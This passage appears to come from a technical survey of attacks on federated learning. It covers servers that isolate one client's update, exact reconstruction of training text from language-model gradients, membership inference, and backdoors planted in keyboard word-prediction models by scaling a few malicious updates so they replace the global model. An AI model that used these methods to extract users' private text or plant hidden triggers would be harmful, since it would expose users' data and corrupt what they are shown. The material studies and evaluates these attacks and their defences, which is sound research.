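A server that cannot send clients different models may still be able to choose which clients are grouped with C. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that runs A and B itself and has both report zero, so the sum contains only C's update. In a round of $M$ clients, the server needs $M-1$ fake clients and control over who takes part.

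Google researchers once added 189 devices of their own to Gboard's live training for a research project. An operator can clearly add its own devices, but 189 is far fewer than the 6,499 needed to surround one phone in a round of Gboard's British English training. The operator would have to add thousands more or run a much smaller round, but Zhang and colleagues say that Google's code reviews enforce a minimum round size. Boenisch and colleagues reply that two or three employees can often approve a code change, so a small conspiracy might be enough.

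Fake clients also weaken distributed differential privacy because they can omit their shares of the noise, leaving only the target's own small share. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of noise as "another layer of protection even against a malicious server", which is true, but it protects very little when only one client is honest.

The target has almost no way to detect the attack, because it receives a plausible model and cannot tell who owns the other devices. A key directory helps only if someone other than the operator decides who may join. Gboard's check for genuine devices would not stop Google, because Google runs the check and could use genuine phones anyway.

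### Models that store individual records

A server can also alter the model so that it can recover exact training records from the update. In a fully connected layer, every neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias. If a neuron processes a single record $x$, the gradient for its weights is $g\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $g$, where $g$ measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the loss. For $x = (2, 5)$ and $g = 0.3$, the server receives $(0.6, 1.5)$ and $0.3$. It divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover $(2, 5)$.

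With 100 records in the batch, the gradients add up, so the division normally gives a blend of the records. But a ReLU neuron's gradient includes contributions only from the records that activate it. If only one record does, the division returns that record exactly.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, make this happen often by rescaling the weights so that few records activate each neuron. In batches of 100 records, they recovered without error more than half of the photographs from ImageNet and more than 65 per cent of the film reviews. Their server needs a model with a suitable layer, a small sample of similar data and, in the basic version, access to individual updates.

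*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the server inserts a layer that sorts records by a simple property, such as the average brightness of an image. One neuron responds to every image above a certain brightness, and the next responds to every image above a slightly higher threshold. When the server subtracts one neuron's gradients from the other's, only the contribution from images between the two thresholds remains. If just one image falls in that range, the server gets an exact copy of it. With 128 such ranges, the attack recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. The server has to know roughly how brightness varies among users' images, which it can estimate from a small sample of similar images.

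This attack works on a sum as well as on a single update, because the total gradient from ten clients with 100 images each is the same as the gradient from one client with all 1,000. In an extreme test, Fowl and colleagues recovered one photograph from an update computed on 16,384 photographs, after adding about 1 per cent more parameters to the model. Secure aggregation still hides which client the photograph came from, but this one showed a legible licence plate. A server that sent the altered model only to C would also know that the photograph was C's.

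The attacker does not have to run the server. Some platforms let outside organisations train their own models on users' devices. Fowl and colleagues note that one of these organisations could choose a harmful model even though it could not change the client software.

A client could check the model for an unexpected layer or for many neurons with the same weights. Boenisch and colleagues consider Fowl and colleagues' layer easy to detect because of these signs. Fowl and colleagues argue that, to hide the layer, a server could shuffle its neurons, mix in random ones and leave it inactive until needed. They also report that their method recovers more data than Boenisch and colleagues' method. Both teams are judging the stealth of their own attacks, so a client developer should not rely too much on either opinion.

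### What clients and operators can do

| Attack | Signs that a client could notice | Most direct countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient suppression | An update of zero, for everyone except the target | Check that all clients have the same model |
| Canary gradient | Very little, unless clients compare models | Check that all clients have the same model |
| Fake clients | None without independent information about the others | Independent control of identities |
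| Model that stores records | Unusual layers or weights | Review of the model, or enough noise on each device |

The simplest defence against gradient suppression is for a client to withdraw when its update is zero. If every client except the target withdraws, the server has too few participants to remove the masks, so the target's update stays hidden. This defence does not stop the canary gradient attack, which leaves the rest of the update normal.

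To stop both attacks, Pasquini and colleagues propose that clients compare digital fingerprints of the models they received. Clients usually communicate only through the server, so they have to sign the fingerprints to prevent the server from replacing them. The comparison can take an extra round of messages, during which more phones may drop out. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues still recommended a consistency check in their 2025 review.

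Pasquini and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no additional messages. Each client in a pair computes their mask from the pair's shared secret and the model it received. If A and B have one model and C has another, the masks C shares with A and B no longer cancel. Say A still adds 25 and B still adds 62, but C now subtracts 81 and 9. With updates of 0, 0 and 7, the server gets 7 + 25 + 62 − 81 − 9 = 4, a meaningless number. The method fails in *asynchronous* systems, where clients may legitimately train on different versions of the model. It also doesn't help when every client receives the same harmful model.

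Verifying identities independently of the server is easier in a cross-silo project. A group of banks can exchange public keys directly and will notice a fake bank. A keyboard company would need an outside body to certify millions of devices without learning who owns them.

Noise is the only one of these defences that a client can apply without relying on anyone else. Boenisch and colleagues advise people to take part only if they trust the server or add the full amount of noise themselves, even though the noise reduces accuracy. A small amount is not enough, since Fowl and colleagues could still see private content in images recovered with a noise level of 0.01.

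### Google's confidential computation

Google's alternative lets phones check what the server will do with their data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that a phone can allow only a fixed set of approved programs to process its upload. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains how this works when Gboard searches for words missing from its dictionaries.

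1. Google publishes the programs and the rules for using the data, and records their signatures in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. The phone checks that the log includes the rules and the software of the *ledger*, a service that manages the decryption keys. It also checks that the ledger is running in a trusted execution environment.
3. The phone encrypts its new words and uploads them together with the rules.
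4. The ledger releases a decryption key only to the approved programs, and only if they too are running in a trusted execution environment.
5. The programs limit how many words each phone contributes, count them, add noise and discard rare words. Only then does an analyst see the result.

The phone relies on an *attestation*, a statement of exactly which software is running, signed with a key unique to the processor. Google uses AMD's SEV-SNP for this. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar check with Intel's SGX, in which the client compares the running program with the published one and confirms that the protected environment created the encryption key.

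The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the old one took weeks. The old method added noise on the phone, but against a server that looked at individual uploads it guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 10$ per day, which allows one phone's data to make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely. The new guarantee is $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per week, which limits that factor to three.

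This design deals with all three kinds of attack, provided the hardware works. The phone does not train a model that the server could manipulate. Fake clients cannot dilute the noise, because the protected program adds the full amount however many clients are real. A program altered to store records would not match the one in the log. Someone still has to read the published code to check that it is safe, because the log entry only shows which program Google runs.

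### Physical attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the kind of processor that Google's system relies on. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

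Intel and AMD encrypt these data, but the encryption is deterministic. The same value in the same place always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. SC Media reports that the researchers exploited this. They extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attestation key is especially valuable because its holder can sign false statements about what a machine is running. A phone could verify a signature for a program in the public log and then encrypt its data for a machine with no protection. The researchers attacked the processors, not Google's service, so they did not show that Gboard's data were exposed.

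The need for physical access rules out most outsiders but not the operator of the data centre, whom trusted hardware is supposed to restrain. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations, so the main barrier is the data centre's locks, cameras and staff rules, which the operator also controls. The hardware still makes abuse harder, because a dishonest employee who once needed only to change the server's code would now have to install a device in a guarded machine or find another flaw. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* acknowledges that its guarantees are "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

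In May 2026 Google announced a system designed to protect data even if the hardware's security fails. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels, leaks through indirect signs of what a processor is doing. The system therefore runs a new form of secure aggregation inside the trusted execution environment. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds up the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of clients hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise added. Someone who broke into the processor would find individual values only in encrypted form. Phones also no longer have to stay online for several exchanges, a requirement that had limited the use of secure aggregation.

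To read one phone's data, an operator would now have to defeat the hardware and get the committee's help. Fake clients could again be a risk because the committee members are clients, and Gascón and Raykova do not say how many members could collude without compromising security. The first planned use is to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service recognises unwanted content.

So far the method only produces totals, so it cannot yet protect the text that Gboard's new system uses to train language models.

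## One participant reconstructing another's training text

Secure aggregation and protected processors can stop the server from reading one client's update, but clients in the next round still receive a global model that includes the summed updates. An ordinary client can work backwards from that model and, in a project with few clients, may recover whole sentences from another client's training data.

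### Subtracting one global model from the next

In the FedAvg example with clients A, B and C, the parameter moved from 0.500 to 0.528. A receives both models, so it can calculate the combined change of +0.028. Subtracting its own contribution, 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.010, leaves +0.018 from B and C. Dividing that by their combined weight of 0.9 gives their average update, +0.02.

If B drops out, A's 100 examples and C's 600 have weights of 1/7 and 6/7, and the parameter rises by 0.0486. A subtracts its own share, 0.0143, and divides the remaining 0.0343 by 6/7 to get 0.04, which is exactly C's update.

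If there are only two clients, each can obtain the other's individual update, as a server can when it reads updates separately. Either client could then use Suliman and Leith's method to recover words from the other's training text for a keyboard model like Gboard's. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the attacking client needs only the total from the server.

The attacker needs two consecutive global models and has to know its own weight in the average. A bank or hospital that takes part in every round would usually have the models and could often find out the weight. A phone rarely gets two consecutive models. Gboard makes each phone wait, usually for days, before taking part again, and by then the model has gone through many more rounds.

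### How DAGER turns an update into text

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover text exactly from an update to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's update.

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers. This $d$ is the model's *hidden dimension*, 768 in the smallest GPT-2. An early layer multiplies the lists by a matrix of weights $W$. If $Z$ contains the lists for all the client's tokens and $Q = ZW$ is the result, the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

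$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is therefore a mixture of the lists for the client's own tokens. Suppose that $d = 3$ and the client trained on two tokens. Their lists are two arrows in three-dimensional space, and every mixture of them lies on one plane. The attacker works out the plane from the gradient and keeps every token in the vocabulary whose arrow lies on it. A token that the client did not train on would lie on the plane only by coincidence. But if the client trained on three tokens, the mixtures normally fill the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test.

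The attack therefore works reliably only while the update contains fewer than $d$ tokens. To find their order, the attacker repeats the test at the next layer, where each list also depends on the preceding tokens. The attacker extends a sentence one token at a time and keeps the extensions that pass.

Petrov and colleagues recovered about 98 per cent of the tokens from batches of 32 film-review sentences on GPT-2, but only 3 per cent from batches of 64. On LLaMA-2 7B, whose embedding dimension $d$ is 4,096, they recovered more than 99 per cent from batches of 128. A single update from a larger model can therefore reveal more text.

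This limit matters more to a participant than to a server, because when several clients contribute, the participant sees all their tokens at once. Four clients with 16 film-review sentences each would already be too many for DAGER on GPT-2.

### Recovering sentences and subtracting them

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, found a way past this limit. Their attacker is a client that follows the protocol. If $c$ clients with equal weight take part, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are successive global models and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the attacker computes

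$$G = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

Here $G$ is the average gradient, $G_{\text{own}}$ is the attacker's own gradient, and the *residual* $R$ is the average gradient of the other participants. The attack then repeats four steps.

1. It lists the tokens that the other clients used. Many models have one table for tokens they read and another for tokens they predict. In such a model, a row of the input table has a non-zero gradient only if that token appeared in someone's text, however many tokens there are in total.
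2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring continuations that match the gradient and that the model considers probable.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and compares it with the residual, token by token. If the sentence was in the training data, its gradient should be present at the same scale for each token, except where other sentences interfere. At least three tokens must agree, including one near the end.
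4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and starts again with what is left. It stops when it finds nothing new.

In a small example, each token's row contains a single number. The other clients trained on "send the signed lease." and "the clinic called.", and the residual is the average of the two gradients. The full stops have no input gradient because the model predicts nothing after them.

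| Token | Gradient of the lease sentence | Gradient of the clinic sentence | Residual | Residual after subtracting half the lease gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| the | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| signed | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| lease | −8 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| clinic | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| called | 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The attacker tests the lease sentence by dividing the residual by that sentence's gradient, token by token. The ratio is 0.5 for "send", "signed" and "lease", but 2 for "the", which also appears in the other sentence. Three tokens have the same ratio, so the attacker accepts the sentence. The clinic sentence gives 0.67, 0.5 and 0.5. Only two of these ratios match, so it fails for now. After the attacker subtracts half the lease gradient from the residual, the entry for "the" falls from 4 to 3, and the clinic sentence gives 0.5 for all three tokens.

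In a real model each row contains hundreds of numbers, which makes an accidental match much less likely. In one test with 128 film-review sentences, the first pass recovered 51 sentences and seven more passes recovered another 49. The attack recovered none without the gradient evidence in step 2, so it was not just guessing plausible English.

### How close the tests come to a real service

Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2 per cent of the other clients' sentences exactly, from combined updates covering up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. They also report 100 per cent precision, meaning that every sentence the attack returned was correct. The 80.2 per cent probably comes from the language model GPT-J-6B with 16 clients, each contributing 64 sequences of 16 tokens, because this is the only combination they list with exactly four times as many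 tokens as the hidden dimension. That would be about 820 of 1,024 sentences.

They also tested two smaller models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and took their text from film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron and medical papers. The main tests used between 4 and 32 clients. Results for Pythia-160M, with sequences of 16 tokens, show how quickly recovery declines as the clients contribute more text:

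| Sequences in the combined update | Tokens relative to hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 times | 100 (78%) | 123 (96%) | 117 (91%) |
| 512 | 10.7 times | 42 (8%) | 48 (9%) | 76 (15%) |

The total amount of text mattered more than the number of clients who supplied it. With eight-token sequences, the attack recovered 43 per cent of 512 sentences when they came from 64 clients and 41 per cent when they came from four.

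Precision also fell, from 100 per cent to 80 per cent with emails of up to 64 tokens and to 67 per cent with 96 tokens. The full method requires a particular arrangement of layers, which Pythia and GPT-J have. GPT-2 arranges its layers differently and uses a single table for reading and predicting tokens. A reduced version of the attack returned 57 sentences from GPT-2, of which 38 were correct. Shrikanth and colleagues note that small models meant for phones usually share one table too.

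Their comparison understates how much text DAGER can recover. They report that DAGER recovered no complete sentences in any of their tests. One reason is that it cannot recover the last token when a model is learning to predict the next one, so a sentence missing only its full stop counts as a failure.

The attack worked equally well across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local training steps. It recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, a rule that rescales each parameter's change, but Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed. The attack needs little computing time. With 64 sequences of 16 tokens, it took between 11 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

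Keyboard services are far from meeting these conditions. Gboard's British English training combined thousands of phones per round, used a different type of network and added noise. A few law firms fine-tuning a shared language model with plain averaging would come much closer, especially if each trained on a small batch between reports. A firm that trained on thousands of documents per round would probably be safe from this version of the attack because there would be too much text to separate.

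The consequences could be serious when the conditions hold. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered names, telephone numbers and a street address from one averaged update on 128 email sequences. The average does not show which client supplied a sentence, but a letterhead or signature in the recovered text might.

### Noise and low-rank fine-tuning

Clipping had no effect on the attack, because a sentence's tokens still share a common scale afterwards. But every amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tested reduced exact recovery to zero.

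But noise that stops one attack may not stop another. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) added noise to individual updates from Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. DAGER failed completely at the smallest amount they tried, a standard deviation of 0.00001. In the earlier example, noise tilts the plane slightly, so the correct arrow no longer lies on it and a yes-or-no test rejects the right token. TIGER instead starts with random lists of numbers and gradually moves them as close to the plane as possible. It then picks the nearest real tokens.

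With noise of 0.001, it still scored 71 per cent for token overlap on a single 16-token sequence, but only 19 per cent on a batch of eight. Rounding the updates to 16 bits also stopped DAGER but barely affected TIGER. Shrikanth and colleagues did not test rounding this coarse, so it is unclear whether it would stop their attack.

TIGER's attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's gradient and knows the number and lengths of the sequences behind it. A participant in a two-client project could be in much the same position. With more clients, the participant would face the same limit as with DAGER, because TIGER also requires the number of tokens to be smaller than the hidden dimension.

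Kalikman and colleagues overstate their results by calling them the first successful reconstructions under differential privacy, since they added noise without clipping and gave no formal guarantee. They also added noise only up to 0.001, although in their test the model's accuracy barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01.

A full differentially private system protects better against participants than against the server. Gboard's server adds noise before it changes the global model, so a phone that subtracts one version of the model from the next gets only a noisy sum. The published guarantee limits what a participant can learn from that sum.

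Many projects avoid retraining a whole language model. In *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, clients leave the original model unchanged and train only small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack lists tokens using the input table's gradients, which LoRA clients don't send. DAGER can still work, but only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64.

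*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this restriction by using a malicious server, which sends clients a tampered pretrained model and tampered LoRA matrices. These are designed so that each column of a gradient consists almost entirely of one token's list. Different layers reveal different parts of the text. An ordinary participant cannot do this because it does not control what the other clients receive.

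### Membership inference by a participant

A participant that cannot reconstruct any of another's training data may still be able to check whether that data includes a specific record, such as a certain patient's record at another hospital or, in a recommender system, another user's rating of a certain film. Nasr and colleagues studied passive and active versions of this attack in 2019.

To test whether a record is in another client's training data, a passive participant measures the global model's loss on it in every round. The loss usually falls further for records in the training data, and a series of models provides more evidence than the final one. An active participant sends updates that raise the model's loss on the record (*gradient ascent*). If another client has the record, its training pushes the loss back down; otherwise, the loss tends to stay high.

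*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares several attacks on Texas100, a collection of hospital records. With FedAvg and evenly distributed data, the passive attack was right 64 per cent of the time, gradient ascent 83 per cent and the paper's own poisoning attack 90 per cent. Interfering with training made the attacks more accurate, but these averages do not show how confidently an attacker can identify any one person.

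In a test with 1,000 members, whose records were in the training data, and 1,000 non-members, one attack might identify 100 members with certainty and guess at random for everyone else. It would get about 1,050 answers right, or 52.5 per cent. Another attack might be right 60 per cent of the time for everyone but never certain about anyone. The second attack has higher average accuracy, even though only the first reveals with certainty that 100 people's records were in the training data.

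Researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it may mislabel only a few non-members as members. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed one such error per 1,000 non-members. They trained an image classifier with ten clients and ran seven attacks, some from a client's position and some from the server's. The table compares four of the attacks by this measure and by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

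| Attack | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | 0.65 | 10.5% |
| FTA-L | 0.80 | 2.2% |
| FedMIA-II | 0.82 | 12.4% |
| SeqMIA | 0.89 | 10.6% |

Loss-Series had the lowest AUC of the seven attacks but found almost five times as many members as FTA-L. An average such as AUC can also make a defence look better than it is. When two of the ten clients trained with differential privacy, the AUC of Loss-Series fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the share of members it found rose to 15.6 per cent. Bai and colleagues warn that protecting only some clients can make those clients' records stand out from everyone else's.

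FedMIA-II found 13 per cent of members when all the clients had similar data and 76 per cent in the setting where their data differed most. Separate organisations often have different kinds of data, so tests with evenly distributed data may understate their risk.

These results are for images. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) deals with text, but its attacker is a server that reads each client's gradients, so its success rates do not apply when the attacker is another participant.

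*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with genetic data from 13 members and 103 non-members. With a very weak privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 200$, the stronger of two attacks identified four of the 13 members at a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 10$, neither attack identified any. This is encouraging for differential privacy, but with only 13 members, the result is still compatible with an attack that would expose up to one member in five.

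## Backdoors planted by a small share of clients

A client that receives the global model also helps to change it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018; conference version 2020), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that a few malicious clients could make a word-prediction model suggest a word of their choice after a particular phrase, without making its other suggestions worse. Later researchers accepted that the method works but disputed whether a real attacker could control enough clients to use it.

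### The attacker's aim

The attacker wants to influence the words suggested to people as they type. One of the ten test backdoors completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and another completes "search online using" with "Bing". Users trigger the backdoor themselves by typing an ordinary phrase, so a company could advertise this way without touching anyone's phone. Researchers call this a *semantic* backdoor. With an *artificial* backdoor, the attacker has to add something to the input, such as a pattern of pixels in a photograph. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, still tests word prediction with almost the same pasta sentence.

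An honest client trains the model to predict every word in its text. The malicious client takes ordinary text, replaces the end of each sequence with the trigger phrase and the chosen word, and trains the model to predict only that last word. It also uses a much lower learning rate than the honest clients. The resulting model differs little from the global one except after the trigger.

### How one update survives the average

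Suppose that 100 clients with equal weight take part in a round, and that an attacker who controls one of them needs to raise a parameter from 0.500 to 0.600. If the malicious client reports +0.10, this adds only 0.001 to the average, and the backdoor has almost no effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker therefore multiplies the update by 100 and reports +10, which adds 0.10 to the average. The other 99 clients also affect the average, but late in training their honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel out, so the parameter ends up close to 0.600.

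Doing this for every parameter replaces the whole global model with the attacker's. If $G^t$ is the current global model, $L_i$ is client $i$'s model after training, $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ is the number in the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, the server computes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (L_i - G^t)$$

To install a model $X$, the attacker submits

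$$\tilde{L} = G^t + \gamma\,(X - G^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

The factor $\eta/n$ cancels $\gamma$, so the new global model is approximately $X$. An attacker who doesn't know $\gamma$ can start with a small value, increase it each time the server selects a malicious client, and check whether the backdoor works in the next global model.

FedAvg accepts oversized malicious updates because it doesn't limit the size of an update. An operator can't simply reject every unusual update, because people write about different things and honest updates therefore also differ widely. Learning from that variety is one of the reasons for using federated learning.

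### Eight clients out of 83,293

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an LSTM with ten million parameters. They used public Reddit posts from November 2017 and treated each of the 83,293 users with between 150 and 500 posts as a client. The server picked 100 clients per round.

A single malicious client in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary text. Honest training then gradually overwrote the backdoor, though even a weak one, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with unusual trigger phrases lasted longer. Most of the model's parameters belong to the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the lists for words in its own text. Few clients write about something like "pasta from Astoria", so few of them undo the attacker's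 changes. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

The researchers also let the server choose clients at random for 100 rounds and varied the number of malicious ones. When eight clients (0.01 per cent) were malicious, the backdoor's average success rate reached 50 per cent. An attacker who only poisoned the training data, without scaling the update, needed 2.5 per cent of the clients, or about 2,080, though the paper's introduction puts this number at 400. On either figure, scaling reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of at least 50.

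The 50 per cent is higher than random selection would normally produce. The server would pick at least one of the eight malicious clients in slightly under 1 per cent of rounds, so there is a 38 per cent chance that none of them would take part in 100 rounds. If the model started clean, and the backdoor worked perfectly from the first malicious update and never faded, its average success over the 100 rounds would still be only about 36 per cent. Lucky draws may explain the higher figure. The single-round result does not depend on such luck and is stronger evidence that the method works.

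### Degrading the model and the objection about attackers

An *untargeted* or *Byzantine* attack is poisoning that makes the model worse on all inputs. Unlike a backdoor, it lowers overall accuracy, but a small drop can still go unnoticed and could benefit a competitor. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that an operator whose model is right 80 per cent of the time may not know that honest training would have reached 85 per cent.

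Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that research on these attacks assumes far too strong an attacker. In leading attack papers, the attacker controls up to 25 per cent of the clients, which would be 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent a realistic maximum for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01 per cent for one who writes updates directly, which requires breaking into the device. Such an attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or take over other people's, and avoid malware detection and checks for genuine devices. The attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app, though engineers with that much access to people's phones could earn more from bank fraud.

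These limits do not rule out the 2018 attack, because eight clients out of 83,293 is just under 0.01 per cent. Google estimated that 15 million phones were available to train one of its US English models. An attacker would need 1,500 phones to control 0.01 per cent of them, which would cost $37,500 at $25 each. The engineering and the device checks are probably a greater obstacle than the price.

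Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted attacks within their limits. When 0.01 per cent of clients wrote harmful updates and the server used plain averaging, a classifier of handwritten characters lost accuracy, although the paper gives the loss as ten percentage points in one place and about two in another. When the server limited the size of updates or used another protective rule, the loss was at most about one point. In most tests, this held even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

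This is good evidence that simple defences prevent an attacker from ruining a large system's model. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors, which the experiments did not cover. According to the paper's appendix, simply mislabelling training data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack.

### The 2026 experiment

Chen and colleagues applied the same objection to backdoors in March 2026. In tests on six datasets, they simulated 100 clients and made 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each round and used FedAvg with no defence against poisoning.

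| Dataset | Task | Type of model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Sort small photographs into 10 classes | Image network (ResNet18) | 2,000 |
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters | Image network (ResNet18) | 2,000 |
| AGNews | Sort news articles into 4 topics | Small language model (TinyBERT) | 500 |
| IMDB | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | Small language model (TinyBERT) | 500 |
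| Purchase100 | Sort shopping records into 100 classes | Simple layered network | 500 |
| Texas100 | Sort hospital records into 100 classes | Simple layered network | 500 |

They ran all six of their backdoor attacks on images, and the first four in the next table on text and records.

| Attack | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Replace | Install the attacker's model, as in the 2018 attack |
| DBA | Split the trigger into parts and give each malicious client one part |
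| EdgeCase | Use rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have |
| Neurotoxin | Change parameters that honest training seldom changes |
| CerP | Coordinate malicious clients so that each update looks harmless |
| A3FL | Adapt the attack as training proceeds |

Each attack ran under two sets of conditions. Under "ideal" conditions, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under "practical" conditions, some clients had many examples of a class that was rare in other clients' data, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates.

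Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. The change was greatest on the two sets of records, Texas100 and Purchase100. On Texas100, EdgeCase worked consistently, while DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin did much worse at every number of malicious clients. On Purchase100, Replace mostly failed. DBA reached a high success rate there at one number of malicious clients, but the model's normal accuracy also collapsed, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR10, AGNews and IMDB. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker.

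EdgeCase's success on Texas100 fits the 2018 finding about unusual phrases, since in both cases honest clients have little data that would overwrite the backdoor. But the experiment doesn't show that records are safer than text or images in general, because the type of model, number of classes and number of rounds changed along with the type of data, and any of these could have affected the result.

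Chen and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results to random client selection, because earlier studies often let attackers take part on a fixed schedule. Their experiment can't confirm this because, by their description, the server picks clients at random under both sets of conditions and only the data, devices and connections differ. Since all three change together, it is also unclear which of them weakened the attacks.

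The results for Replace are also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether Chen and colleagues scaled up the malicious updates. Their description of Replace includes scaling, but they also say that a practical attacker should never do it, because it damages normal accuracy and many operators could see the oversized update. If they left scaling out, they tested something close to the unscaled attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found ineffective. They also do not give the exact triggers or the share of poisoned data on each malicious client, which makes the experiment difficult to repeat.

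The paper tests no defences, so it cannot show which attacks would still work against clipping or a more selective way of combining updates. Chen and colleagues also programmed untargeted attacks, but left out the results because they were incomplete.

Even the "practical" attacker is stronger than one a phone keyboard would be likely to face. The share of malicious clients is 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Ten of the 100 clients take part in each round, so a single malicious client would take part about 50 times in 500 rounds and 200 times in 2,000. In the Gboard models for which Google published figures, no phone took part more than eight times. The experiment is closer to a project with dozens of organisations, where some sit out each round.

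### Measuring success over the last tenth of training

Many earlier studies report only how often the backdoor works after the final round. That can be misleading, because the success rate may rise and fall sharply between rounds. The invented example below shows two attacks over the last ten rounds of a 100-round training run.

| | Steady attack | Erratic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success by round (%) | 70, 72, 68, 71, 69, 70, 72, 68, 70, 70 | 10, 95, 5, 90, 10, 15, 95, 10, 5, 95 |
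| Success in the final round | 70% | 95% |
| Average success | 70% | 43% |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 points | 42 points |
| Loss of normal accuracy | 1 point | 20 points |

If the operator releases a version from one of these ten rounds at random, the steady attack has the higher expected success rate, 70 per cent against 43, although the erratic attack does better in the final round. The erratic attack also lowers the model's accuracy so much that the operator would probably not release the model.

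Chen and colleagues therefore average the success rate over the last tenth of training and report how much it varies. If $R$ is the set of those rounds and $s_t$ is the success rate in round $t$, then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} s_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} (s_t - \mu)^2}$$

They call the second measure a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. Their printed formula also includes one round too many. For a run of 500 rounds, it adds up 51 success rates and divides by 50, so a perfect attack would score 102 per cent. This hardly affects comparisons between attacks.

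Normal accuracy and its variation were measured over the same rounds. On both image datasets and both sets of records, some attacks with a high average success rate also varied greatly from round to round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a looser standard, counting an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round. That makes sense for a service that deploys every new global model immediately. Google tests the models for its keyboard, Gboard, and releases only selected versions, so the average is more informative for Gboard.

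### How often malicious clients take part

Chen and colleagues' figure of 71 malicious clients out of 100, for a 99 per cent chance of at least four in a round, is correct only if the server can pick the same client twice in one round. A real server picks ten different clients. If $M$ of the 100 are malicious, the chance is then

$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{10} \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{100-M}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

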